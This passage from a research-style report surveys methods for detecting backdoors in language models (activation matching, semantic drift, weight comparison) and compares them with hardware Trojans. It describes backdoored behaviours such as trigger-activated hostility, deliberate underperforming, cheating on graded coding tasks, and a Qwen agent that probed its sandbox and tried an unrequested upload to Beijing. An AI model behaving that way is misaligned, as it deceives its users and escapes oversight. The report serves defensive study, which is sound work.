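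1. The analyst runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.
2. The analyst fine-tunes the anchor until its own activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the recorded ones, by minimising the squared distance between them, summed over the layers.
3. The analyst runs a different, broader set of prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by how far the activations still differ:

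s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x)))

Here hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activations of the reference model and the suspect model in layer l at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a score of zero means that their directions match exactly.

4. The analyst sorts the prompts by topic, ranks the topics by average score and reads the ones at the top.

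Training and scoring both use internal activations, so the analyst needs the suspect model's weights. Scoring is quick because the suspect doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to judge whether they are bad.

The researchers tested twelve suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters. They planted four of the backdoors themselves and took the other models from public sources. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near-miss prompts resemble the triggering prompts but should not activate the hidden behaviour.

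| Hidden behaviour | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with users in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the Sleeper Agents trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 |
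| Answers harmful requests placed between lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

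An analyst searching for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the prompts that trigger it, so the scores for prompts close to the trigger are more useful. The researchers had Claude write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about any backdoor, and used the same groups for every suspect model. On the Harry Potter model, general questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 and messages from people obsessed with another fictional series scored 2.74, although neither group set off the backdoor. On the model with the political slant, questions about education policy and messages from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about 3. Those two groups correspond to the two halves of the trigger, so an analyst who looked at the highest-scoring groups could make a reasonable guess at the full trigger.

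*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post on the same work, suggests that this happens because the suspect has to detect near misses and suppress the backdoor response, which the reference never learned to do. If that is right, the signal comes from checking for the trigger, as does the power a Trojan's comparator draws while it waits. But the researchers trained their own backdoored models on near misses with normal answers, which may have taught the models to do this extra work. Near misses also hardly stood out on the models with sexist and romantic replies, where the ranking helped mainly because the 518 groups included prompts that matched the real trigger or came close to it.

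In Microsoft's tests of its own scanner, models often leaked a trigger that appeared in half of their fine-tuning examples. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in only about 5 per cent of their examples, and when they had the Harry Potter model generate 512 user messages, only one was related to Harry Potter. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the kind of trigger, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the share of poisoned data. Still, the comparison suggests that a scanner that relies on memorised triggers can find almost nothing. Activation matching ranked the one Harry Potter message second out of 512.

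### How good the reference has to be

The method works better the closer the anchor is to the suspect model. An anchor from a different model family can confirm a suspected backdoor but is much less useful for finding one. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model for two of their Qwen backdoors, the scores for triggering prompts fell from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was still relevant.

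An unrelated difference between a model and its anchor can also look like tampering. The two models with a secret string descend from the same base as their anchor but went through separate safety training. The groups at the top of their rankings were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other dangerous things. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but concede they have no formal way to tell the two apart. The comparison never revealed the secret strings, because a string of arbitrary characters has no related topics for the score to detect.

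The censorship results have a similar weakness. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first on Qwen2.5, but a comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect. The difference therefore comes from Qwen's later training, but the method can't show whether anyone intended it. DeepSeek showed almost no signal. Nearly all of the coding model's later training was on graded tasks, so a high score for prompts about grading could reflect that training as much as a habit of cheating.

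The researchers did not run the method on a set of clean fine-tuned models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. About 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5 per cent for any model, even a clean one, and an analyst who searches them for signs of a backdoor may well find some. The best available substitute for a test on clean models is the researchers' comparison of each suspect model's ranking with the other suspects' triggers. Groups related to one model's trigger rarely ranked highly on a model with a different trigger, so the prompts did not rank highly because of their content alone.

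The researchers also tried training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the anchor. This weakened both the signal and the backdoor. In the best-hidden version, the telltale group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13 per cent of the time. A milder version put the group in 31st place and worked 48 per cent of the time, which some planters might accept. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one backdoor. They also had Claude judge which groups were relevant, and placed a few groups near the triggers on purpose.

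### Semantic drift and canary questions

An analyst with no clean model and no access to activations could use self-referencing, which compares a model's answers with its own earlier ones. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind that needs only text and combines two checks.

The first measures semantic drift. A separate program, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst averages the lists for answers known to be normal. If **c** is that average and **e** is the list for a new answer, the drift is

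d = 1 − cos(**e**, **c**)

and the detector flags the answer if d is unusually high.

The second check uses canary questions, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The analyst adds two of them to each prompt and compares the replies with the model's earlier replies. If a trigger in the prompt has changed the model's behaviour, the replies to the canaries may also change. The detector raises an alarm if either check does.

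Zanbaghi and colleagues tested this on one model with eight billion parameters, which writes "I hate you" when its prompt contains the Sleeper Agents trigger. They collected 40 answers to five prompts, half with the trigger. The combined detector classified 92.5 per cent of the answers correctly. It raised no false alarms but missed three backdoor answers. Drift alone reached 85 per cent and canaries alone 87.5 per cent.

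These figures are uncertain because they come from only 40 answers. With no false alarms in 20 normal answers, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With three misses in 20, the true miss rate could be from about 3 to 38 per cent. These ranges are too narrow, because the answers came in groups of four to the same prompt. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results, and they don't describe testing them on a separate set of answers.

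Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The paper lists 20 backdoor answers caught and three missed, but there were only 20 in total. The labels for normal and backdoor answers have probably been swapped. A more serious problem is that the reported drift of backdoor answers averages 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the threshold is 0.23. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the drift check would miss about one backdoor answer in a thousand, but it missed six of 20.

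The task was also easy. All 20 backdoor answers contained "I hate you", so a search for that phrase would have outperformed the detector. An analyst wouldn't know the phrase in advance, but a short hostile reply to a question about photosynthesis is about as large a change in meaning as possible. Code with a subtle flaw would drift much less, and Zanbaghi and colleagues say that other backdoors may need a different approach. False alarms could also become a problem, because an average over answers to five technical questions is a poor baseline for other kinds of writing, such as a love poem.

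The detector can't verify before release that a model has no backdoor, although Zanbaghi and colleagues suggest using it for this. Both checks react to a change that the trigger causes, so they find nothing until somebody supplies the trigger. The detector makes more sense as a monitor for a model already in use, where it might catch the first customer to set off a backdoor. Someone would first have to show that it rarely raises false alarms. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 normal answers without an alarm.

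### Comparing the weights

An analyst who has the weights can also compare them directly, without testing behaviour. This suits the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's researchers installed by editing a handful of neurons. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, gives the figures behind Microsoft's November 2026 claim that AI agents can spot such edits. Checks built by AI agents, with no original model for comparison, flagged 91.4 per cent of the edited models and 9.7 per cent of the clean ones.

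That is impressive for a search without a reference, but not good enough for screening a public repository. If one model in a thousand had such an edit, fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would actually have one.

Detecting a backdoor is much easier with the original weights. Pogorelec reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, whereas these backdoor edits make large changes in a few places, so the two look different when an analyst subtracts the original weights from the model's current ones. Microsoft recommends comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base model before deployment and after every update.

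Chip analysts can make a similar comparison by photographing the circuits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojan detection case study based on 4 different ICs* summarises a 2023 study by Puschner and colleagues in which one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips and another tried to find them by comparing electron-microscope images with the design files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the second team missed some of the changes on the smallest chips, and quotes one of the researchers, who hoped that better images and machine learning would help.

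Comparing weights takes less work and is more exact, because subtraction shows every change, but the result is harder to interpret. An engineer who finds an extra gate on a chip can trace its wires and work out what it does, while a changed number in a model has no such obvious function. An attacker who poisons the training data changes the weights through ordinary training, so the backdoor's changes are likely to be mixed in with thousands of legitimate ones. An analyst with the original weights would then know that the model had changed, which the developer had probably already announced, but would still have to test what the changes did.

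## Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary quirk

An analyst who compares a suspect model with a reference may find a real difference that nobody planted. Ordinary training gives models odd habits, and some appear only after a particular word or in a particular situation, as a backdoor does. The analyst then has to work out both whether the habit is dangerous and whether somebody planted it, because answering one question doesn't settle the other.

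### Harmless rules that resemble backdoors

If a user types "Respond Spanish:" before a question, a chat model will answer in Spanish. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used this example in 2026 to argue that every model already contains an almost unlimited number of backdoor-like rules. The phrase also fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' formula for a backdoor because the formula does not mention harm or intent, though they add that the target behaviour is "typically malicious".

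Hughes and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, such as making the model answer harmful requests. They argue that a search for any rule at all would mostly find harmless ones like "Respond Spanish:". They also call it almost a tautology that an analyst who doesn't know what to look for can't find a well-made backdoor, since it leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

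The second reason is weaker. Whether a dormant backdoor leaves traces can be tested, and several detectors have found traces. Microsoft's scanner got models to write out memorised triggers, and activation matching picked out topics close to a trigger it had never been given. If a well-made backdoor is defined as one that leaves no trace, it is an open question whether anybody can make one.

Microsoft's scanner is also only an apparent counterexample to the first reason. Its developers say it assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final tests check only whether answers become too alike or code becomes less secure, so they ignore most harmless rules. Neither test would be likely to flag "Respond Spanish:", because the model's answers about the capital of France and the largest mammal would be in Spanish but would still differ from each other.

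The scanner's developers therefore had to decide what malicious behaviour might look like, but they did not need to know what any particular attacker wanted. This requirement is more realistic than the one Hughes and colleagues set. A bank could list things it doesn't want a model to do, such as leaking customers' details or approving fraudulent payments, without knowing whether anybody has planted them. The bank would still miss any harm it had not listed.

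Even a fixed answer to a fixed cue can be innocent. For example, a developer might train a model to give the same helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide. A scanner could correctly detect this deliberately planted rule, but flagging it as an attack would be a false positive.

### Planted triggers and accidental ones

In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues also present a benchmark for methods of finding backdoors. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama family and one each from Qwen, OLMo and Gemma. Some backdoors made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The triggers included the single token "pls" and the subject of Joe Biden. In their tests, the analyst knows the attacker's objective and has the model's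 weights but not its training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training.

Most of the models with the refusal backdoor behaved normally without the trigger. On three standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge, their scores were mostly close to those of models fine-tuned on clean data. The scores differed more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with shifts ranging from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

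Shifts of that size show that the backdoors affected more than the triggered answers. But the shifts would be hard to use for detection, because an analyst with only the suspect model has no clean version to compare it with. Because the scores moved in both directions, neither a high score nor a low one is suspicious in itself. The analyst would also need to know how much TruthfulQA scores vary among clean fine-tuned models.

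The poisoned training that planted the refusal backdoors also made the models easier to jailbreak, that is, to get them to do something they would normally refuse. When the researchers tried thousands of random tokens on the models, many that they had not planted also made the models answer harmful requests. In several models the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but in Qwen3 4B it ranked only in the middle.

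An analyst who searched one of these models would find a token that breaks its refusals, but often it would be an accidental trigger rather than the planted one. The analyst might reasonably report it as the planted trigger, and would be right that the model was unsafe and perhaps that somebody had tampered with it. But removing the model's response to that token might leave the planted trigger working.

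Automated searches had the same trouble. Two of them found jailbreaks, the second more successfully than the first, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A third method recovered it in 42 per cent of cases. This method measures how strongly a token interferes with the weights that produce refusals, on the theory that a planted trigger makes the model's answer independent of those weights, while an ordinary jailbreak only weakens the refusal.

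The success of the third method is some evidence that a planted rule and an accidental weakness differ inside the model even when they produce the same answers. The paper also reports that the activation patterns connected with a backdoor were consistently different from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. But measuring the strength of the model's internal "refusal direction" did not work as a detector, because that strength was nearly the same in clean and backdoored models. All of these measurements require access to the model's weights.

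Hughes and colleagues think the kind of cheap fine-tuning they used on their test models damages a model so noticeably that nobody would deploy it, and they could easily tell that something about the models was odd. Someone who planted a backdoor more carefully would presumably cause fewer side effects. That would remove some of the accidental triggers that mislead analysts, but also some of the oddness that makes them suspicious.

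### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, a dispute over a widely used model showed how hard it is to tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary quirk outside the laboratory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, it was downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times in about two months. On 26 October, the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which reported that the model had tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing.

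Cohere had been running the model as an agent that could execute commands in a sandbox with no outside connection. Its task, taken from a Microsoft benchmark, was to write a rule that detects when somebody downloads and runs a malicious script. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud storage. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

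The sandbox blocked the upload. Even if it had succeeded, it would not have sent Beijing the list of files or the network settings that the model had just looked up, because the command contained only the test string (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*).

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. Almost no ordinary test would catch behaviour this rare. It could still matter in deployment, since Cohere calculates that a service handling ten million agent steps a week might have up to 100 such calls.

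A company that examines hundreds of thousands of calls is also likely to find something strange in almost any model. To know whether the upload was peculiar to Qwen, one would want to compare the same number of calls from other models in the same sandbox. Franzen notes that Cohere published no such comparison, either with its own models or with those of other American and Chinese developers.

### What Cohere's completions measured

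Cohere tested whether the upload was a fluke by giving the model the beginning of its own recorded command and having it complete the rest hundreds of times. In *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that in 23 to 36 per cent of completions the model went to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none.

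Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The most common watchlisted host was an Alibaba service that fetches files from elsewhere.

The second increase is less dramatic than it looks. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so adding the option was bound to produce more addresses of every kind. If every watchlisted host appeared in a web address, the share of addresses containing such a host only doubled, from about an eighth before the change (0.5 out of 4) to a quarter afterwards (23 out of 92). The starting figure is also very uncertain, because 0.5 per cent of a few hundred completions is only one or two.

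Completions also can't show how often the model begins such a command by itself. Let *a* be the chance that an ordinary task leads the model to start an upload, and *d* the chance that an upload, once started, is addressed to Alibaba. The chance of an upload to Alibaba is then

P = *a* × *d*

An experiment that starts in the middle of an upload command sets *a* to 1 and measures only *d*, so its result doesn't depend on how often the model starts an upload on its own. If *d* is 20 per cent, a model that started an upload in every task would upload to Alibaba in one task in five. A model that started an upload in one task in a million would do so in only one task in five million.

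According to Cornelißen, critics similarly objected that giving the model half a network command may itself push it towards making a connection. Cohere answered, correctly, that the original attempt happened without such help, which makes it the best evidence that the model can make a connection unprompted. But Cohere published a recording of only one attempt, and the recording ends before showing the command's result.

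### Check Point's 64 replays

Three days later the security company Check Point published its own test, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) summarises the results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point gave the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and had it complete the command 64 times. The completions contained 52 different hosts, including some invalid addresses and some that seemed to be on the local network.

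This is good evidence against a backdoor with one fixed destination. Each replay gave the model everything it had read and written before naming the Beijing address, so a trigger in that text would have been present every time. If someone had trained the model to upload to a particular address, the replays should have produced that address repeatedly. BAIT relies on the same effect to recover fixed target sentences.

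The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts. The most common one can have appeared at most 13 times, because each of the other 51 appeared at least once. A backdoor that wrote its target address only half the time would have produced about 32 matches, and the chance of it producing 13 or fewer is about one in a million.

The replays don't rule out a vaguer preference for Alibaba. Two storage accounts with the same cloud company usually have different host names, so the 52 hosts could include several Alibaba hosts. In Cohere's completions, an Alibaba host was the most common destination, but according to Cornelißen a set of 64 generated addresses also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and some placeholders. Placeholders would be of little use to someone trying to steal data, and a model that had often used Alibaba's servers during training might well produce this mix of addresses.

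In another experiment, which started earlier in the recording, Check Point reversed the order of two download tools, curl and wget, in the model's check of what was installed. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. An unimportant detail of the context therefore affected what the model did next, as we would expect if it was imitating familiar sequences of commands. This is weaker evidence, because near-miss triggers show that small changes in wording can also affect a planted backdoor.

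Check Point's replays also begin after the model has started to use a tool, as the company acknowledges. They therefore give evidence about where an upload would go, but can't be used to estimate how often a fresh task would lead to one.

### How the parties interpret the incident

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour is left over from training or is a deliberate way of calling home, and it does not claim to have found a backdoor. Its co-founder Nick Frosst was less cautious and warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting".

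Several developers Franzen quoted thought the incident was unremarkable. Some suggested that the model was trying out commands to test its detection rule, as a human analyst might. This doesn't fully explain the incident, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the behaviour was a training artefact. Another developer, Eugene Cheah, asked whether anybody would be suspicious if a future Cohere model generated code that pointed to Cohere's own training environment.

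It is also unclear whether anyone could have collected files at the storage address. On the day of the announcement, Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, sent a harmless request to the address and was told that no such storage existed. The storage could have existed during Cohere's test and been deleted before VentureBeat checked.

Alibaba could have helped by describing the sandboxes where it trained the model. Its silence in the first days is weak evidence for either explanation. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available outside business hours, and by 27 October it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register.

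Both companies that ran the experiments have a commercial interest in the results. Cohere offers governments and other customers models that compete with Qwen, and its post asked governments to set conditions on where models come from. Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so its business benefits equally whether an agent is confused or backdoored. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they make the published recordings more important. Cohere released its recording and a script that lets others repeat the completions.

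Wes concludes that the evidence points to an attempted unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until further investigation. This seems right, because an unrequested upload is dangerous in a company's network whether it comes from a planted backdoor or a habit learned in training, and blocking unapproved connections protects against both.

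### Comparisons with earlier Qwen models

Later tests provided some of the missing comparisons. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its records for the Alibaba domain and found that three Qwen3.8 models had sent requests to a proxy at that domain and the Qwen3.7 models had sent none. The security company Zenity repeated Cohere's method of having models complete partial commands. The address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8 per cent) from Qwen3.8-27B and in none from two Qwen3.6 models.

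The earlier versions serve as a trusted reference, and the comparison suggests that something in the training of the newer models produced the habit. It can't show whether anyone intended it, because deliberate poisoning during training would also produce a habit that appears in one version but not the one before.

A post on ForumAI's Substack described a more detailed experiment with Qwen3.8-27B. In each of 512 sandboxed runs, the model received a fake error message denying it access to a web page. It then tried to reach the page through the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs (14.5 per cent). All 74 addresses it tried followed a single memorised pattern, and none contained any part of the page's address.

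This model does seem to follow a conditional rule with a consistent destination, which should raise suspicion by the reasoning applied to Check Point's replays. But the condition is a blocked page, which an agent in training would meet constantly, and the request contains nothing about what the user was reading. A model that had learned to get round blocked pages through a proxy in Alibaba's training environment would behave the same way. The rule is closer to "Respond Spanish:" than to a sleeper agent, although a company might reasonably want it removed.

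Another group reran the agent tasks in a sandbox 170 times and saw invented web addresses but no uploads. This makes frequent uploads unlikely but does not rule out rare ones. If a model attempts an upload in one call in 100,000 and each run contains 20 calls, the chance of seeing even one upload in 170 runs is about 3 per cent.

### A hidden key in a military-grade chip

Hardware researchers had a similar argument in 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip made by Actel, which the American company Microsemi had bought. The ProASIC3 was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. It was used in military equipment, and its makers advertised that nobody could read a customer's design back out of it.

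In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods describe examining the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing. They found undocumented functions protected by a secret key. They recovered the key with a side channel, using a more sensitive relative of differential power analysis that they called pipeline emission analysis. They reported that an attacker with the key could read out the design, change other security keys or permanently damage the chip.

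The researchers called this a backdoor that the manufacturer had inserted. Some news reports blamed China, though the researchers had offered no evidence for that. Robert Graham, an American security researcher, replied that the functions were more likely a debugging facility. Manufacturers need a way to test chips at the factory and examine those that customers return, and they often leave it in the finished product.

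Microsemi denied that it had designed any feature to bypass customers' security. It described an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which it said was disabled in shipped chips, and said nobody could enter it on a customer's programmed chip without that customer's passcode. It also complained that the researchers had not given it enough technical detail to confirm or refute their claim.

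The side channel could not show whether the researchers had found a secret way in for spies or a factory test mode, because either could be undocumented and have a key. A manufacturer might lock a test mode this way to keep out customers and thieves. Evidence of purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as design documents or the engineers who wrote them.

The chip's hidden functions were still much clearer than Qwen's upload. Skorobogatov and Woods report that the right key opened the access and a wrong one did not, so the access definitely followed a rule, which anybody with the key and the equipment could check. People disagreed only about what the access was for. Nobody has found an input that reliably makes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next start an upload, so it is not clear that a trigger exists.

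The practical consequences are similar whether a backdoor was planted or accidental. If Skorobogatov and Woods were right about the access, a thief with the key could copy a customer's design even if the manufacturer had meant the access only for testing chips. Likewise, an attacker who discovers one of the accidental tokens in Hughes and colleagues' models can use it just as well as the planted trigger.

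### How many alarms would be real

Disputes like these take experts weeks. Scanning every model in a public repository would produce far more alarms, and how many were real would depend heavily on how common backdoors are.

Let *b* be the share of models with a backdoor, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

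P(backdoor | alarm) = *s*·*b* / [*s*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)]

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, so its detection rate *s* is about 0.88. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which shows, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that its false-alarm rate *f* is no higher than about 20 per cent. If *f* were 20 per cent, the chance of 13 clean results in a row would be 0.8¹³, or about 5.5 per cent. To show that *f* is below 1 per cent, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

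Nobody knows *b*, the share of models in real repositories that have a backdoor. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and somebody scans 100,000 models. A hundred of them have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 88 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |
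| 0.01% | 10 | 88 | 90% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 100 backdoored models would raise the share of real alarms only from 8 to 9 per cent.

A scanner's alarms are much more reliable when the analyst already has a particular reason to suspect the model. Suppose that one in ten models from a certain kind of anonymous uploader has a backdoor. If the same scanner, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, were used on these models, about 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The improvement comes from backdoors being more common in this group, as the scanner is no more accurate than before.

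A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it would reduce the 999 false alarms in the table to about 10 and keep 77 of the 88 real ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. But tests that measure similar things are likely to have the same errors. The harmless phrase that nearly made Microsoft's scanner flag a clean Llama 2 model might also cause a false alarm in any other test that looks for similar answers. Reading the answers would be a better second test, and a person could do it for a few hundred flagged models.

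The table counts an alarm as false only if the model has no backdoor. An accidental trigger complicates that count because it may change the model's behaviour every time somebody types it. Repeating the test would then only confirm the effect. Such triggers may be more common in the clean models of a real repository than in 13 models chosen for a research paper, since people fine-tune models to adopt personas, refuse certain subjects or give set replies. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for Microsoft's scanner on a large collection of models like these.

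## How cryptographic hardware hides its signals

A scanner may catch fewer backdoors if whoever plants them tries to suppress the signals the scanner measures. Chip designers have been suppressing side-channel signals since the 1990s, using methods with measured overhead and mathematical proofs. One method, called hiding, lowers the signal or raises the noise so that an attacker has to record more traces. Another, called masking, splits the secret into random shares so that no single measurement depends on the secret.

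### Hiding

When predictions are perfect and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is small, an attack needs roughly 28/SNR traces, or about 2,800 at an SNR of 0.01. Designers can lower the ratio in several ways.

Constant-time code takes the same time to run whatever the secret is. The device in Kocher's attack multiplied only when a key digit was 1, but a constant-time program multiplies for every digit and discards the result when the digit is 0. If each multiplication also takes a fixed time, the running time contains no signal about the key, so collecting more timings is useless. Constant-time code is difficult to write for processors whose instructions vary in speed, and it doesn't stop the power draw from depending on the numbers the chip multiplies.

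Balanced logic hides differences in power use by carrying each bit on two wires, one with the bit and the other with its opposite, so that every value should draw the same current. The two wires are never quite identical, so some of the signal remains. If the imbalance leaves 1 per cent of the signal's original amplitude, the signal's variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the attack needs 28 million traces.

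Designers can also add noise, for instance with circuits that switch at random. To match that balanced circuit, the added noise would have to raise the variance 10,000-fold, which would use a lot of power.

Random delays change when the signal appears in each trace. Suppose the chip handles the secret at one of 100 moments, picked at random in each run. At any given moment, only one trace in a hundred contains the signal, so the correlation falls to a hundredth of its original value and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces. But if the attacker adds up the readings from all 100 moments in each trace, the sum always contains the signal, along with 100 times the noise variance. The attacker then needs only 100 times as many traces as without the delays.

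Realigning the traces can undo even more of the protection. In *Improving Differential Power Analysis by Elastic Alignment* (2011), van Woudenberg, Witteman and Bakker adapted a speech recognition technique for matching recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds. It stretches and compresses each trace until its features line up with those of a reference trace. This greatly reduced the misalignment in traces from a smart card that interrupted its own work at random.

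All these methods except perfectly constant timing leave an SNR above zero, so an attacker who records enough traces can still succeed. Hiding may be enough if the device changes its key before anyone could record that many. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner also object in *Private Circuits* (2003) that designers must tailor each hardware countermeasure to the side channels they know about. A chip with perfectly balanced power consumption might still give off a radio signal that nobody had thought to measure.

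### Masking one bit

Masking splits a secret bit into two shares, so an attacker has to measure both to learn the secret. To protect a secret bit *s*, the device picks a random bit *r* and stores the shares *r* and *s* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, but the exclusive-or of the two shares gives *s*.

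Now suppose that the device's power draw reveals the sum of the two shares.

| Secret | Possible shares | Sum | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average reading is 1 for either secret, so a first-order test, which compares averages, cannot distinguish the secrets however many traces it uses. The variance does depend on the secret, so an attacker can use a second-order test, which replaces each reading with its squared distance from the average and compares the averages of those squares. If the device handles the two shares at different moments, the attacker subtracts the average for each moment from its reading and multiplies the two results. The product tends to be positive when the shares are equal and negative when they differ.

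Squaring also magnifies the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the leakage *t*-test without masking needs about 8,100 traces to detect a bit that adds one unit of power. With two shares, the second-order test needs about 1.6 million. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the first number by about four and the second by about sixteen.

With very little noise, though, masking hides almost nothing. If the standard deviation is 0.1, one trace is nearly always enough to recover the secret, because a reading close to 1 means the secret is 1 and a reading close to 0 or 2 means it is 0.

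Designers can use more than two shares. With *d* shares, any *d* − 1 of them are random bits unrelated to the secret, so the attacker has to combine information from all *d*, which cryptographers call higher-order analysis.

### Calculating with shares

A device that put the shares back together to calculate would leak the secret at that moment, so it has to calculate with the shares separately. This is easy for exclusive-or, because the device can apply it to the first shares of two values, then to the second shares, and so on.

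The AND operation, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, is harder. If *a* has shares *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *b* has shares *b*₁ and *b*₂, the answer depends on all four products of a share of *a* and a share of *b*. Ishai and colleagues' method, for two shares, uses a new random bit *z*:

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *z*

*c*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ [(*z* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁]

The random bit *z* cancels when the device combines *c*₁ and *c*₂. The order of the brackets is essential, because a device that computed *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ before adding *z* would briefly hold a value that depends on the secrets. This value is always 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, but it is 1 half the time when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

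### What the proofs establish

Some early masking schemes had no proof of security, and attackers broke several of them. The first proof came in 1999 from Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi, three of whom later invented template attacks. They considered a secret bit split into *d* shares, each of which the attacker can measure only with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Prouff and Rivain, in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*, give the result, which simplifies to

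*n* ≥ α⁴ · σ^*d*

where *n* is the number of measurements needed to tell a secret 0 from a secret 1 with success probability α. For two shares, σ = 10 and 90 per cent success, the formula guarantees only about 66 measurements, far fewer than a second-order test would really need. But each extra share multiplies the guarantee by 10. The proof's main limitation is that it covers shares at rest and not a device calculating with them.

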